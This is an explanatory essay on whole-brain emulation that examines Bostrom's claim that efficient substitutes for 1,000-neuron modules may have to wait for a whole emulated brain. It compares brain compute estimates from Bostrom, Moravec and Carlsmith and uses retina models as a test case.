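# Bottom-up whole-brain emulation, cheap substitutes for 1,000-neuron modules, and the other routes to human-level AI

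## Copying a brain and the other ways to build human-level AI

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed route to human-level artificial intelligence in which engineers copy a brain instead of designing a mind from scratch. They would map the brain's cells and connections, model them in software, and run the model on a large enough computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, describes the idea as the logical endpoint of computational neuroscience, the field that builds mathematical models of neurons and brain systems. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Researchers have fully mapped the nervous systems only of small animals, chiefly a worm with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly, with about 140,000.

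A copy of a human brain would need a great deal of computing, some of which might be unnecessary. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested treating a group of about 1,000 neurons as a module and replacing it with a program that does the same job with less computing. He added that unless engineers can build such modules without first building a whole brain, this reduction in computing will come only after human-equivalent AI, meaning an artificial system about as capable as a person across the range of intellectual work.

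### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. It receives them through dendrites, which branch off from the cell body, and sends them to other cells through a long fibre called the axon. Carlsmith (2020) describes how incoming signals lead to outgoing ones in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, where it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and change the voltage of the next cell.

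Modellers often sum up a synapse in a single number, its weight, which measures how strongly a spike arriving there pushes the receiving neuron toward or away from firing. Weights change with use, and neuroscientists think that lasting changes underlie learning and memory. The brain also passes signals in other ways, and Carlsmith's list includes chemicals that drift through the tissue and affect many neurons at once, direct electrical contacts between cells, and a possible role for non-neuronal cells. It is an open question how much of this a copy would have to include.

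An adult human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, according to figures collected from the literature in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up only a tenth of its volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Synapses are harder to count. Estimates range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or about 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. This tenfold range is a reason to distrust any very exact estimate of the resources needed to run a copy of a brain.

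A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Zanichelli and colleagues compare making one to making a map from satellite photographs, which involves taking extremely sharp pictures, outlining every object in them, and then labeling the objects. For a human brain, the pictures would have to be at least ten times sharper than a map of the whole Earth from the best current satellites. The finished map would show the brain at only one moment, though neurons keep growing new connections and losing old ones. It would also lack most of the chemistry. Nearly all connectomes so far were made with electron microscopes, which show the shapes of cells well but reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which channels a membrane contains.

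### Simulation and emulation

"Emulation" comes from computing, where it means running one machine's software on another by reproducing the first machine's low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory if the brain still held a trace of it, and otherwise report having no such memory. Many different brains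 could have produced the same diary, so no amount of training on it can determine which one did.

Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour the original brain might have shown under the same noise, not that it match the original spike for spike. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start can grow until the copy behaves differently from the original.

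The "chosen level of detail" in this definition could be any of the eleven the roadmap lists, from the abstract information-processing modules of early AI down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most people at the Oxford workshop expected an emulation to need a middle level, somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also follow the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. Moving to a higher level reduces the computing needed but requires more understanding, because the modeller has to know what a piece of brain does before replacing it with something simpler.

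Bostrom's modules are hard to place on this scale. If engineers replaced every group of 1,000 neurons with a program that had the same inputs and outputs, the result would be an emulation at the level of modules but only a simulation at the level of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom see nothing wrong with mixing levels. They give the example of an emulator of an old computer, which need not step through every instruction behind a mathematical function if the new computer's processor can produce the same answer faster. That works because programmers know exactly what the function should return. Nobody knows this for a piece of cortex, so a program fitted to its recorded outputs has the same weakness as the model trained on the diary and may go wrong on the first input that nobody tried.

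### The three steps of an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and running a model.

Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. One method uses a fluorescent substance that responds to calcium to make active neurons light up, and films them through a microscope. It can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it is too slow to detect individual spikes in many types of neuron. Thin probes covered in electrodes can detect individual spikes to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand neurons at a time. No group has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution.

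Mapping comes after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the pictures and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

In the last step, modellers turn all this into equations. The wiring diagram determines which neurons connect to which, and the recordings help to set quantities the diagram doesn't give, such as how readily each neuron fires. The modellers hold back some of the recordings and check whether the model predicts them. They can also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

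The 2008 roadmap divided the job differently, into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. Recording a living brain was not a main capability then, but it had become one by 2025 because nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's behavior from its shape and connections alone.

The modeler must also decide how detailed each neuron should be. A point neuron has no spatial structure. In its most common form, it adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. A compartment model divides the neuron into electrically linked pieces, so that the voltage in a distant branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. Each piece may have its own equations for the opening and closing of membrane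 channels, which take a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Two to five pieces may be enough for many purposes, though some models use thousands. Compartment models can reproduce effects that a point neuron cannot, such as a branch that responds only when two signals reach it together. Synapses require additional computation, and because there are so many of them, they often account for most of the total.

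### Counting computation

Bostrom measures the required computing power in "ops", or operations per second. Later authors mostly use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The units are not strictly the same, since Bostrom's figure for the brain comes from counting the bits that pass through its synapses rather than arithmetic operations. But estimates in this field routinely differ by factors of a thousand, so the mismatch hardly matters.

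The raised figure in a power of ten gives the number of zeros after the one, so 10¹⁴ is a hundred trillion and 10¹⁷ is a thousand times as much. A job that takes one day on a computer running at the higher speed would take nearly three years on one running at the lower speed. Bostrom's range for the human brain runs from 10¹⁴, if substitutes replace the 1,000-neuron modules, to 10¹⁷, if they don't.

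Simulating a point neuron at 40 operations per millisecond takes 40,000 (4 × 10⁴) FLOP/s. According to Bostrom, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use as a reference point, reaches about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly a million times as many. But Carlsmith warns that a machine's FLOP/s can go unused if it lacks the memory to hold a model or cannot move data fast enough.

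### What "bottom-up" covers

Bostrom sorted the approaches to AI software by how much people have to put in by hand. He placed CYC at the high end. A team had spent more than a decade typing in its huge store of facts and rules of thumb, and a program draws conclusions from them. Bottom-up methods rely on learning instead. The version Bostrom described in most detail would take its learning rules from the brain, start from something like the wiring of a newborn's brain, and then receive a rich stream of sights, sounds and touch. One candidate rule is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Bostrom thought the brain might need as few as two or three such rules. The machine would hold nobody's memories and would have to learn as a child does. It would not have to be biologically realistic, as long as the same principles worked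 in it.

Scanning one individual's brain and running the copy is a very different project, but in a postscript added to the paper in October 2005, Bostrom called mind uploading "an extreme version of the bottom-up method". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short essay, again placed whole-brain emulation at the end of a spectrum, as the most extreme form of biological imitation.

The word therefore covers different goals. A researcher studying the brain's learning rules needs to know how synapses change, but doesn't need any particular person's connectome. Someone trying to upload a person does need that connectome, and could in principle copy it without understanding why the circuits have the form they do. Between these goals is an emulation that behaves and learns like a typical member of its species, which Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish from one that resembles a single brain more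 than any other. AI that borrows the brain's principles without copying a brain is often called brain-like or neuromorphic AI.

### The other routes

CYC uses hand-coded knowledge, facts and rules that people write down for a machine to reason with. Simulated evolution produces many variants of a program, keeps those that do best at some task, and varies them again. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, the philosopher David Chalmers considered this the most plausible way to get beyond human intelligence. Networks trained on data, the route that led to large language models, consist of simple artificial neurons. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights of the connections between these neurons to reduce the network's errors. Enhancing biological brains through drugs, genetic selection or better schooling would raise human intelligence directly, so it is more an alternative to human-level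 AI than a way of building it.

In the 2009 essay, Bostrom judged that approaches modelled on biology were more certain to succeed eventually, but allowed that some "unnatural or hybrid approach" might succeed sooner. His claims about modules and routes leave two questions. Can anyone build computationally efficient substitutes for pieces of a brain before anyone has built a whole one? And how does copying a brain compare with the other routes in what it would require and how soon it could arrive?

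## Bostrom's argument that cheap modules may have to wait for a whole brain

Bostrom's thousandfold saving is the ratio between two rough estimates of how much computing a human brain does, one based on counting signals and the other on a comparison with robot vision. Nobody had measured the saving on a real piece of brain.

### Two estimates for one brain

For the higher estimate, Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5 × 10³ synapses each, about 100 signals per second across each synapse, and about 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ ops. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

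The lower estimate, 10¹⁴ ops, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who scaled it up from the retina. It allows each neuron only 1,000 operations per second. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, admits that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that each imitate what about a thousand neurons do together. Each program would use a million operations per second, and a human brain would need about 100 million of them.

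| | Simulating every neuron | Using cheap modules |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 10¹⁷ ops | 10¹⁴ ops |
| Per neuron | 10⁶ ops | 10³ ops |
| Per 1,000-neuron module | 10⁹ ops | 10⁶ ops |
| Bostrom's dates for the hardware | 2015 to 2024 | 2004 to 2008 |

The reduction in computation depends heavily on the assumptions behind the higher estimate. Carlsmith doubts that neurons fire 100 times a second on average, and uses a rate of 0.1 to 1. In Bostrom's formula, that gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ops, only 2.5 to 25 times Moravec's figure. But the formula counts only signals, and a simulation also has to work out from moment to moment whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron for a simple spiking model and a million for one with equations for the membrane channels. At a million each, 10¹¹ neurons need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s again. So cheap modules might reduce the computation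 by a factor of ten or a thousand, depending on how detailed the neurons would otherwise have to be.

Savings of a thousandfold or more are not strange in themselves. Carlsmith gives the example of a graphics processor with 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second. Someone who had no idea how the chip worked might assume that emulating it takes one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. An engineer can skip simulating the transistors because she knows what arithmetic they carry out, but we lack that kind of knowledge about cortex.

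### What a factor of 1,000 is worth in time

Bostrom used Moore's law, the observation that computing power grows exponentially, to estimate when hardware would reach a given number of ops. He considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so if the substitute modules needed 1,000 times fewer ops, sufficient hardware would arrive 10 to 15 years earlier.

The fastest machine of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings, which gives the start of 2004 at the faster rate and the start of 2007 at the slower one. Bostrom's dates are 2004 and 2008. Reaching 10¹⁷ takes sixteen doublings, which gives 2014 and 2022, a year or two before his 2015 and 2024. He presumably used the unrounded target of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which gives the same dates as his.

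The hardware arrived roughly on time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, passing Moravec's estimate. By 2020, when Carlsmith published his study, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This was more than Bostrom had reason to expect, since he thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. He also warned that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines as powerful as the best supercomputers.

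To reach human level on 10¹⁴ ops, researchers would have to simulate 1,000-neuron groups very efficiently, and Bostrom said that too little was known about the neocortex to do this in 1997. He thought the knowledge might be available by 2004 to 2008. But in the next section of the paper, his "wild guess" for when neuroscience would understand the brain's basic principles was 2012. By his own estimates, the 10¹⁴-ops hardware could have been ready several years before anyone knew how to program it.

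### The dependency argument

The claim about order takes up one sentence, and it hangs on a condition: "unless we can build these modules without first building a whole brain". Bostrom (1997), the first version of the paper, has almost the same sentence, but speaks of replacing "groups of thousands" of neurons, so the exact size of a module doesn't seem to matter much. The reasoning behind it can be set out in steps:

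1. To reach human-level AI on about 10¹⁴ ops by this route, engineers need programs that do the work of 1,000-neuron modules for about a thousandth of the computing.
2. Engineers cannot build those programs until they have built a whole brain.
3. A whole brain, once built, is a human-equivalent AI.
4. Therefore the cheap programs will come after human-equivalent AI, and the first human-equivalent AI built by this route will need about 10¹⁷ ops.

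Bostrom uses the word "unless" to leave open whether engineers need a whole brain first, and the conclusion follows only if they do. If engineers can make the modules separately, his relevant range of dates for the hardware is 2004 to 2008. Otherwise, it is 2015 to 2024.

He was also fairly optimistic about modules. He found it plausible that people who could simulate an idealised neuron, and wire such neurons together as the brain does, would by then also be able to replace whole modules with something that needs less computation. At the least, he expected them to have made "some optimizations" by the time a neuron-by-neuron simulation worked, which would lower the 10¹⁷ figure a bit. A tenfold saving found early would equal a little over three doublings of computing power, or three to five years of progress. Bostrom expected some of the saving to come early, so the argument is about how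 much.

### What follows if the saving comes late

If engineers do need the whole brain first, the first emulation will fill a machine of about 10¹⁷ ops. Once its builders learn to replace the modules with more efficient programs, the same machine can run 1,000 copies at human speed, or one copy 1,000 times faster if the work divides well among the processors. Engineers could achieve this gain as fast as they can write and test the programs, whereas hardware improving at Bostrom's rates would take 10 to 15 years to provide it.

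Bostrom argued in the paper that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI because processors would get faster, funding would grow, skills could be copied from one machine to another, and AIs would help to build better AIs. He didn't list the computing power that substitute modules would save as a reason.

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined how hardware and software affect the arrival of human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their talk. If the software is ready before the hardware, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, and the pace of hardware improvement will at first limit growth. If the hardware is ready first, computers will already be far more powerful than one AI needs,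 so the makers can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Shulman and Sandberg call this surplus a hardware overhang, and concluded that an AI delayed by software would lead to a sharper and less predictable takeoff.

Late modules would combine the two situations. The first emulation would need all of its machine's computing power, and spare capacity would appear only later, when the programs needed less computation. Observers who saw one emulation fully occupying the world's largest computer might reasonably expect years of slow growth, but they would be wrong if the thousandfold saving in computation were easy to find.

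In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios from his own guesses about future computing, scanning and neuroscience. In 56 percent of them, computing power was the last requirement to be met. In those scenarios, a million dollars of computing would run between a thousandth of an emulation and one emulation when emulation first became possible. The model fixes the level of detail in each scenario and includes no later savings. A thousandfold saving would raise that range to between one and 1,000 emulations per million dollars. Sandberg thinks emulations start to compete with human workers at roughly a million dollars each, so the saving could turn a scientific demonstration into a large workforce.

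That workforce could also look for further savings. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, described this with a small model in which s is the research done so far, h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where e depends on s because researchers learn how to make emulations cheaper. If e rises in proportion to s, the total amount of research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes those intervals ten times shorter. If e stops rising, research continues at a constant rate. Modules by themselves would raise e by a factor of 1,000 and then stop, because Bostrom doubted that human-level AI could begin on much less than 10¹⁴ ops.

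Shulman's loop also can't start until an emulated engineer costs less than a human one. If the first emulation occupies a supercomputer worth 100 million dollars, people will have to make roughly the first hundredfold cut in cost themselves. This makes an instant takeoff less likely, but has little bearing on what happens once the loop starts. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers a different case, in which AI systems improve AI software, and gives about a 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

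### Why a module might need the rest of the brain

Bostrom doesn't say why anyone would need a whole brain to replace a thousand neurons. The most obvious reason is that engineers have to know which of the module's outputs matter. Copying every spike at its exact time might take as much computation as simulating the neurons, so a program that takes less has to leave something out. Some evidence suggests it could leave out a lot. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Wärnberg and Kumar that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. But activity that looks like noise in the module may still affect the cells that receive it. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons could influence an animal's sensory decisions.

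Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a question of scale separation. A physicist can predict the light of a laser without following each atom, because small-scale events hardly disturb the large-scale pattern. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so a prediction that ignores the small eddies fails. Cheap modules require a separation somewhere above the single neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom thought one might exist at the level of minicolumns, small columns of cells in the cortex, but considered this perhaps less likely than one at the level of synapses.

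Any program fitted to recordings is weakest on inputs it wasn't tested on, and these are hard to avoid because so much of a module's input comes from elsewhere in the brain. Carlsmith describes how neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, respond differently to the same image depending on where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, and the image on the screen explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. An engineer who knew only the image would be missing most of what drives these cells.

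What a piece of cortex does can depend on what it is connected to. Bostrom cites an experiment on newborn ferrets in which the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features after researchers replaced its normal input with input from the visual system. He used this to argue that the brain needs little genetic hardwiring, which would help anyone trying to grow an artificial brain from simple rules. But it also makes it harder to substitute a fixed program for one module, since the substitute would have to change with experience as the neurons do.

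Cheap substitutes can fail outside the conditions their makers had in mind, even when the original is itself a simulation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of simplified brain models, describes how Deschle and colleagues compared networks of simple spiking neurons with equations for the average activity of a whole population. The two agreed only in certain regimes, notably near the point where slow, synchronised rhythms begin. Elsewhere they differed in the strength, frequency or synchrony of the activity. Deschle and colleagues could find these failures because they could run the full network under any conditions they liked, which someone replacing a piece of real cortex can't do.

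Finally, errors may show up only when many modules run together. A slightly wrong program might do no harm alone, but a human brain would need 100 million such modules. Their errors could cancel out, or each module could pass its errors on to the next. A working emulation would let engineers swap in a few programs at a time and see whether anything went wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson expected roughly this. In *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008), a project first makes an emulation as faithful as it can afford. Once that works, its engineers try many shortcuts and check that the emulation stays sane. He expected them to find savings of "several orders of magnitude" easily at first and then run into harder problems. The 2008 roadmap similarly states that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because nobody will yet have the test systems to determine what is necessary.

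In the discussion that followed, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a thousandfold saving would require a deep understanding of how the emulation worked, and that anyone who understood it that well could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that he was measuring savings against a first emulation with far more detail than necessary. This answers the objection well for his own case, since trial and error can show that some chemical detail makes no difference. It works less well for Bostrom's modules. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ is already based on strongly simplified neurons, so engineers would have dropped most of the unnecessary detail before the modules saved anything. Replacing a thousand simplified neurons with one program probably takes more understanding than deleting parts of a neuron. If so, having a whole brain to experiment on might be necessary but not sufficient.

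### Ways around a whole human brain

Engineers could get many of these benefits by emulating an animal's whole brain, without a human-equivalent AI. The roadmap's milestones start with partial emulations, then move to a simple organism such as a worm, then an insect or snail, then a mouse or rat, and finally a human. An emulated mouse would supply realistic inputs to its modules and show what happened when one was wrong.

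The first emulation's heavy computing needs cause delay only if computing power is the last thing missing. In Sandberg's scenarios of that kind, emulations of smaller animals show that the method works while a human brain is still too large to run. Engineers would have the time and a strong incentive to practise replacing modules in those emulations, which weakens the dependency argument in the case where it would matter most. If scanning or neuroscience comes last instead, the hardware is already sufficient and the lack of cheap modules delays nothing.

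How much researchers could learn from an animal depends on how similar its cortex is to ours. Bostrom thought that cortical circuits were remarkably alike across regions and species, and that relatively simple changes in a few basic parameters might explain what is special about humans. If so, methods developed on a mouse should carry over fairly well to humans. They would still need checking in a human brain, because tests on a mouse can't show whether a substitute would damage a person's ability to follow an argument.

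A whole human brain emulated in software would not necessarily be human-equivalent AI. The roadmap's levels of success include an emulation that produces basic brain activity, such as the patterns of sleep or waking, without the full range of human behaviour. Engineers could test some modules on it. They could also test modules on a good emulation that runs slowly. A machine with enough memory but a thousandth of the necessary speed would take about six weeks to simulate one hour. That would be too slow for useful work and very slow for testing, but engineers could still check whether a substitute changed the activity of the surrounding circuits over a few seconds.

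Living brains are available now, so researchers can record what goes into and out of a piece of tissue while an animal behaves, fit a program to the recordings and, in principle, connect the program to the animal in place of the tissue. The living brain would then supply the normal inputs and reveal the program's errors. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggested starting at the edge of the nervous system. Researchers can control the retina's inputs, and its output could serve as the known input to a model of the next stage in the visual system, and so on inward. They warned that heavily studied structures such as cortical columns and the hippocampus might be much harder, because nobody had properly characterised their inputs, outputs or functions.

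Human-equivalent AI might also arrive without emulation and then design the modules itself. The modules would still come after human-equivalent AI, as the argument concludes, but without a whole emulated brain. The estimate of 10¹⁷ ops would not apply to the first such AI, since it covers only machines that simulate a brain neuron by neuron.

### Four questions for each case

Whether engineers need a whole brain to build cheap modules is partly an empirical matter, because researchers have already built substitutes for several pieces of nervous tissue. For each substitute, the argument raises four questions:

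1. **Did its makers manage without an emulated whole brain?** If they did, they have a possible counterexample to the claim that the whole must come first. Using a living brain for recordings or tests still counts as managing without an emulated one.
2. **What did it match?** A program can match individual spikes, average firing rates or only the task that the tissue helps the animal perform. Matching the task may be enough for AI, but an emulation also has to preserve whatever the rest of the brain uses.
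3. **Did it take less computing than simulating the neurons?** A program can predict a module very accurately and still save nothing. The comparison also depends on whether the alternative is a point neuron or a detailed compartment model.
4. **Did it work when connected to the rest?** A substitute that predicts recordings well may fail once its own outputs begin to change the inputs it receives.

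## The retina: a piece of neural tissue matched by a cheap program

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. Moravec used the retina as the basis for his estimate for the whole brain because he had computer programs that seemed to do a similar job.

Photoreceptors, the cells that respond to light, make up most of the retina's 100 million or so neurons. They send signals to bipolar cells, which send signals to ganglion cells, and the axons of about a million ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways, so light on one spot can weaken the response to light next to it. As a result, a ganglion cell responds mostly to contrasts and changes within its receptive field, the patch of the image that affects it.

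### From robot vision to the whole brain

Moravec treated each fibre of the optic nerve as the output of one detector of edges or motion. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection. He allowed ten detections a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing a sequence of images as separate:

10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

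The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he multiplied by 100,000 and arrived at 10¹⁴.

Scaling by the number of neurons gives a much lower estimate. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and the retina 10⁸, so the brain would need only 1,000 times the retina's computation, or 10¹² operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 already exceeded that, so on this estimate Bostrom did not need to wait until 2004 for the hardware. Replacing modules with simpler programs would then take 100,000 times less computation than simulating every neuron, instead of 1,000 times less.

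In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he first scaled by neuron count and got 10¹³. Leaving out the photoreceptors gives the same figure. The retina has only about ten million other cells, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), notes from an interview with a Stanford neurobiologist. Moravec later switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

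Sandberg objected to the switch in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). He argued that the two tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. (He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but by his own numbers it is ten to a hundred times too large.) Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. One neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

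Moravec's argument seems stronger here. Carlsmith cites an estimate of a billion synapses in the retina, or about ten per cell, compared with thousands per cell in the brain. Scaling by synapses gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, close to Moravec's result. But the ratio of volumes is also uncertain. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, while Carlsmith also cites an estimate of 0.4 grams, which would cut the total to about 4 × 10¹². In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec himself called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

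The same step produced the figure of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which led Moravec, and later Bostrom, to think in assemblies of a thousand neurons. But the retina has one output fibre for every 100 neurons, and Moravec's programs use only ten instructions per second per retinal neuron. The rise from ten to 1,000 comes entirely from scaling by volume. On the size of the assemblies, Moravec says only that almost all nervous systems contain some that big. Neither he nor Bostrom measured what a real group of a thousand neurons does or how much computation a program would need to do the same.

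In his comment, Sandberg made a rough estimate using a different kind of module, columns of about 100 cortical neurons. He assumed that each of the roughly 10⁸ columns connects to one percent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, the links alone need 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's total. Communication between modules may therefore take a lot of computation even if simulating the inside of each module takes very little.

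Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) offers one independent check. By his conversion, chess machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of human computing power. He thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took this as support for the conversion. This support is weak because nobody knows Kasparov's efficiency, and one hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

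### What the robot programs left out

In his calculation, Moravec compared his programs with a description of the retina as a million detectors of edges and motion. That description was incomplete, and he used no recordings from ganglion cells.

Ganglion cells come in about 40 types, according to *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025). Some fire when an object moves differently from its background but stay silent when the whole scene shifts, as it does when the eye moves. Others fire near the leading edge of a moving object, compensating for the delay in the photoreceptors. Carlsmith adds that the retina can signal the absence of an expected flash and adjust to changes in lighting. Moravec's estimate was also low for the functions he did include. In 2000 he put a detection at "a few hundred" instructions, and he acknowledged that people can notice flicker up to about 50 flashes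 a second. Those two corrections would raise his estimate from 10⁹ to roughly 10¹⁰ instructions per second.

A longer list of functions needn't mean a much more complicated program. Markus Meister, a neurobiologist at Caltech, argues that one simple circuit explains nearly all of them once its parameters are right. In its basic form the circuit has two stages:

B = K ∗ S

G = Σ w · N(B)

Here S is the pattern of light over space and time. Each bipolar cell applies a filter K, which weights recent light in and around its own small patch, to produce the signal B. The function N then removes or shrinks negative values. A ganglion cell's response G is the sum of the results from many bipolar cells, each multiplied by a weight w.

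The cutting-off explains why, in cats, ganglion cells of a type called Y fire whenever light moves around within their receptive field, even if the total amount of light stays the same. When the light moves, some bipolar cells receive more of it and others less. If N passed on both changes, they would cancel, but it passes on only the increases, so the ganglion cell fires.

Meister treats nearly every cell as a point neuron. One exception is the starburst amacrine cell, whose branches seem to compute motion separately, but modellers can represent each branch as an additional simple unit. Meister also describes three reviewers of a paper on a newly discovered retinal effect. Each independently called the effect new and then explained how the existing model would have predicted it.

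Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, are less satisfied, because most of what is known comes from spots, bars and gratings, and models that work on those often fail on natural scenes. A model with one filter and a threshold does poorly. A model with two layers, much like Meister's circuit, can capture responses to photographs flashed on a screen, but natural films seem to need at least three layers. Meister said that the models of the time explained about 80 percent of the variance in responses to natural scenes (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister*, 2019). So scientists understand the main computations well, but a complete substitute also has to reproduce the remaining fifth of the variance, unless researchers can show that it doesn't matter.

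### Networks that predict the optic nerve's signals

Stephen Baccus and his colleagues showed natural scenes to retinas, recorded a few dozen ganglion cells per experiment, and trained a three-layer network to predict the firing. A cell's response varies a little each time the same scene is shown, which limits how accurately any model can predict it. The network's predictions correlated with the retina's responses about 85 to 90 percent as well as the retina's responses to repeated showings correlated with each other.

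Open Philanthropy's notes also give the computation needed to run the network. Its input is the last 40 frames of 50 × 50 pixels, one for each time step of 10 milliseconds. In each step, the first layer takes 1.87 × 10⁸ operations, the second about 10⁷, and the last, which produces the output for one ganglion cell, only about 11,000. At a hundred steps a second, the total is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, twenty times Moravec's estimate for the entire retina.

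Most of that computation is shared by all the cells that respond to the same patch, however many there are. Baccus could imagine adding outputs for 2,500 ganglion cells, which would raise the total by only about a tenth and reduce the computation per cell to about nine million FLOP/s. At that rate, a million cells would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith got 10¹⁴ FLOP/s from a similar calculation for a network by Batty and colleagues, which captured around 80 percent of the explainable variance in primate cells' responses.

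Baccus and his colleagues also found units inside their network that behaved like the retina's intermediate cells, although they had trained it only on ganglion-cell spikes. That is encouraging, but a network can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. Virgili and Marre describe one that correctly predicted the response to a missing flash. Its developers inferred from its workings that the response arises when bipolar cells with different timing converge on one ganglion cell, but later work traced the timing to an amacrine cell with synapses that weaken with use. A network with the wrong mechanism may fail on new films, and Virgili and Marre note that even carefully trained networks often generalise poorly.

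Newer models have closed some of the gaps. Baccus said in 2020 that his group hadn't checked whether its network reproduced the correlations between cells, which most researchers think carry information. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* describes a network that captures both the cells' sensitivity to the image and the random variation they share. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a model trained on natural films to predict how retinal axons respond in part of the mouse's midbrain. The model also predicted responses to artificial patterns that weren't in its training. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) reports better predictions from changing the network's basic operation, which suggests that accuracy doesn't depend on size alone.

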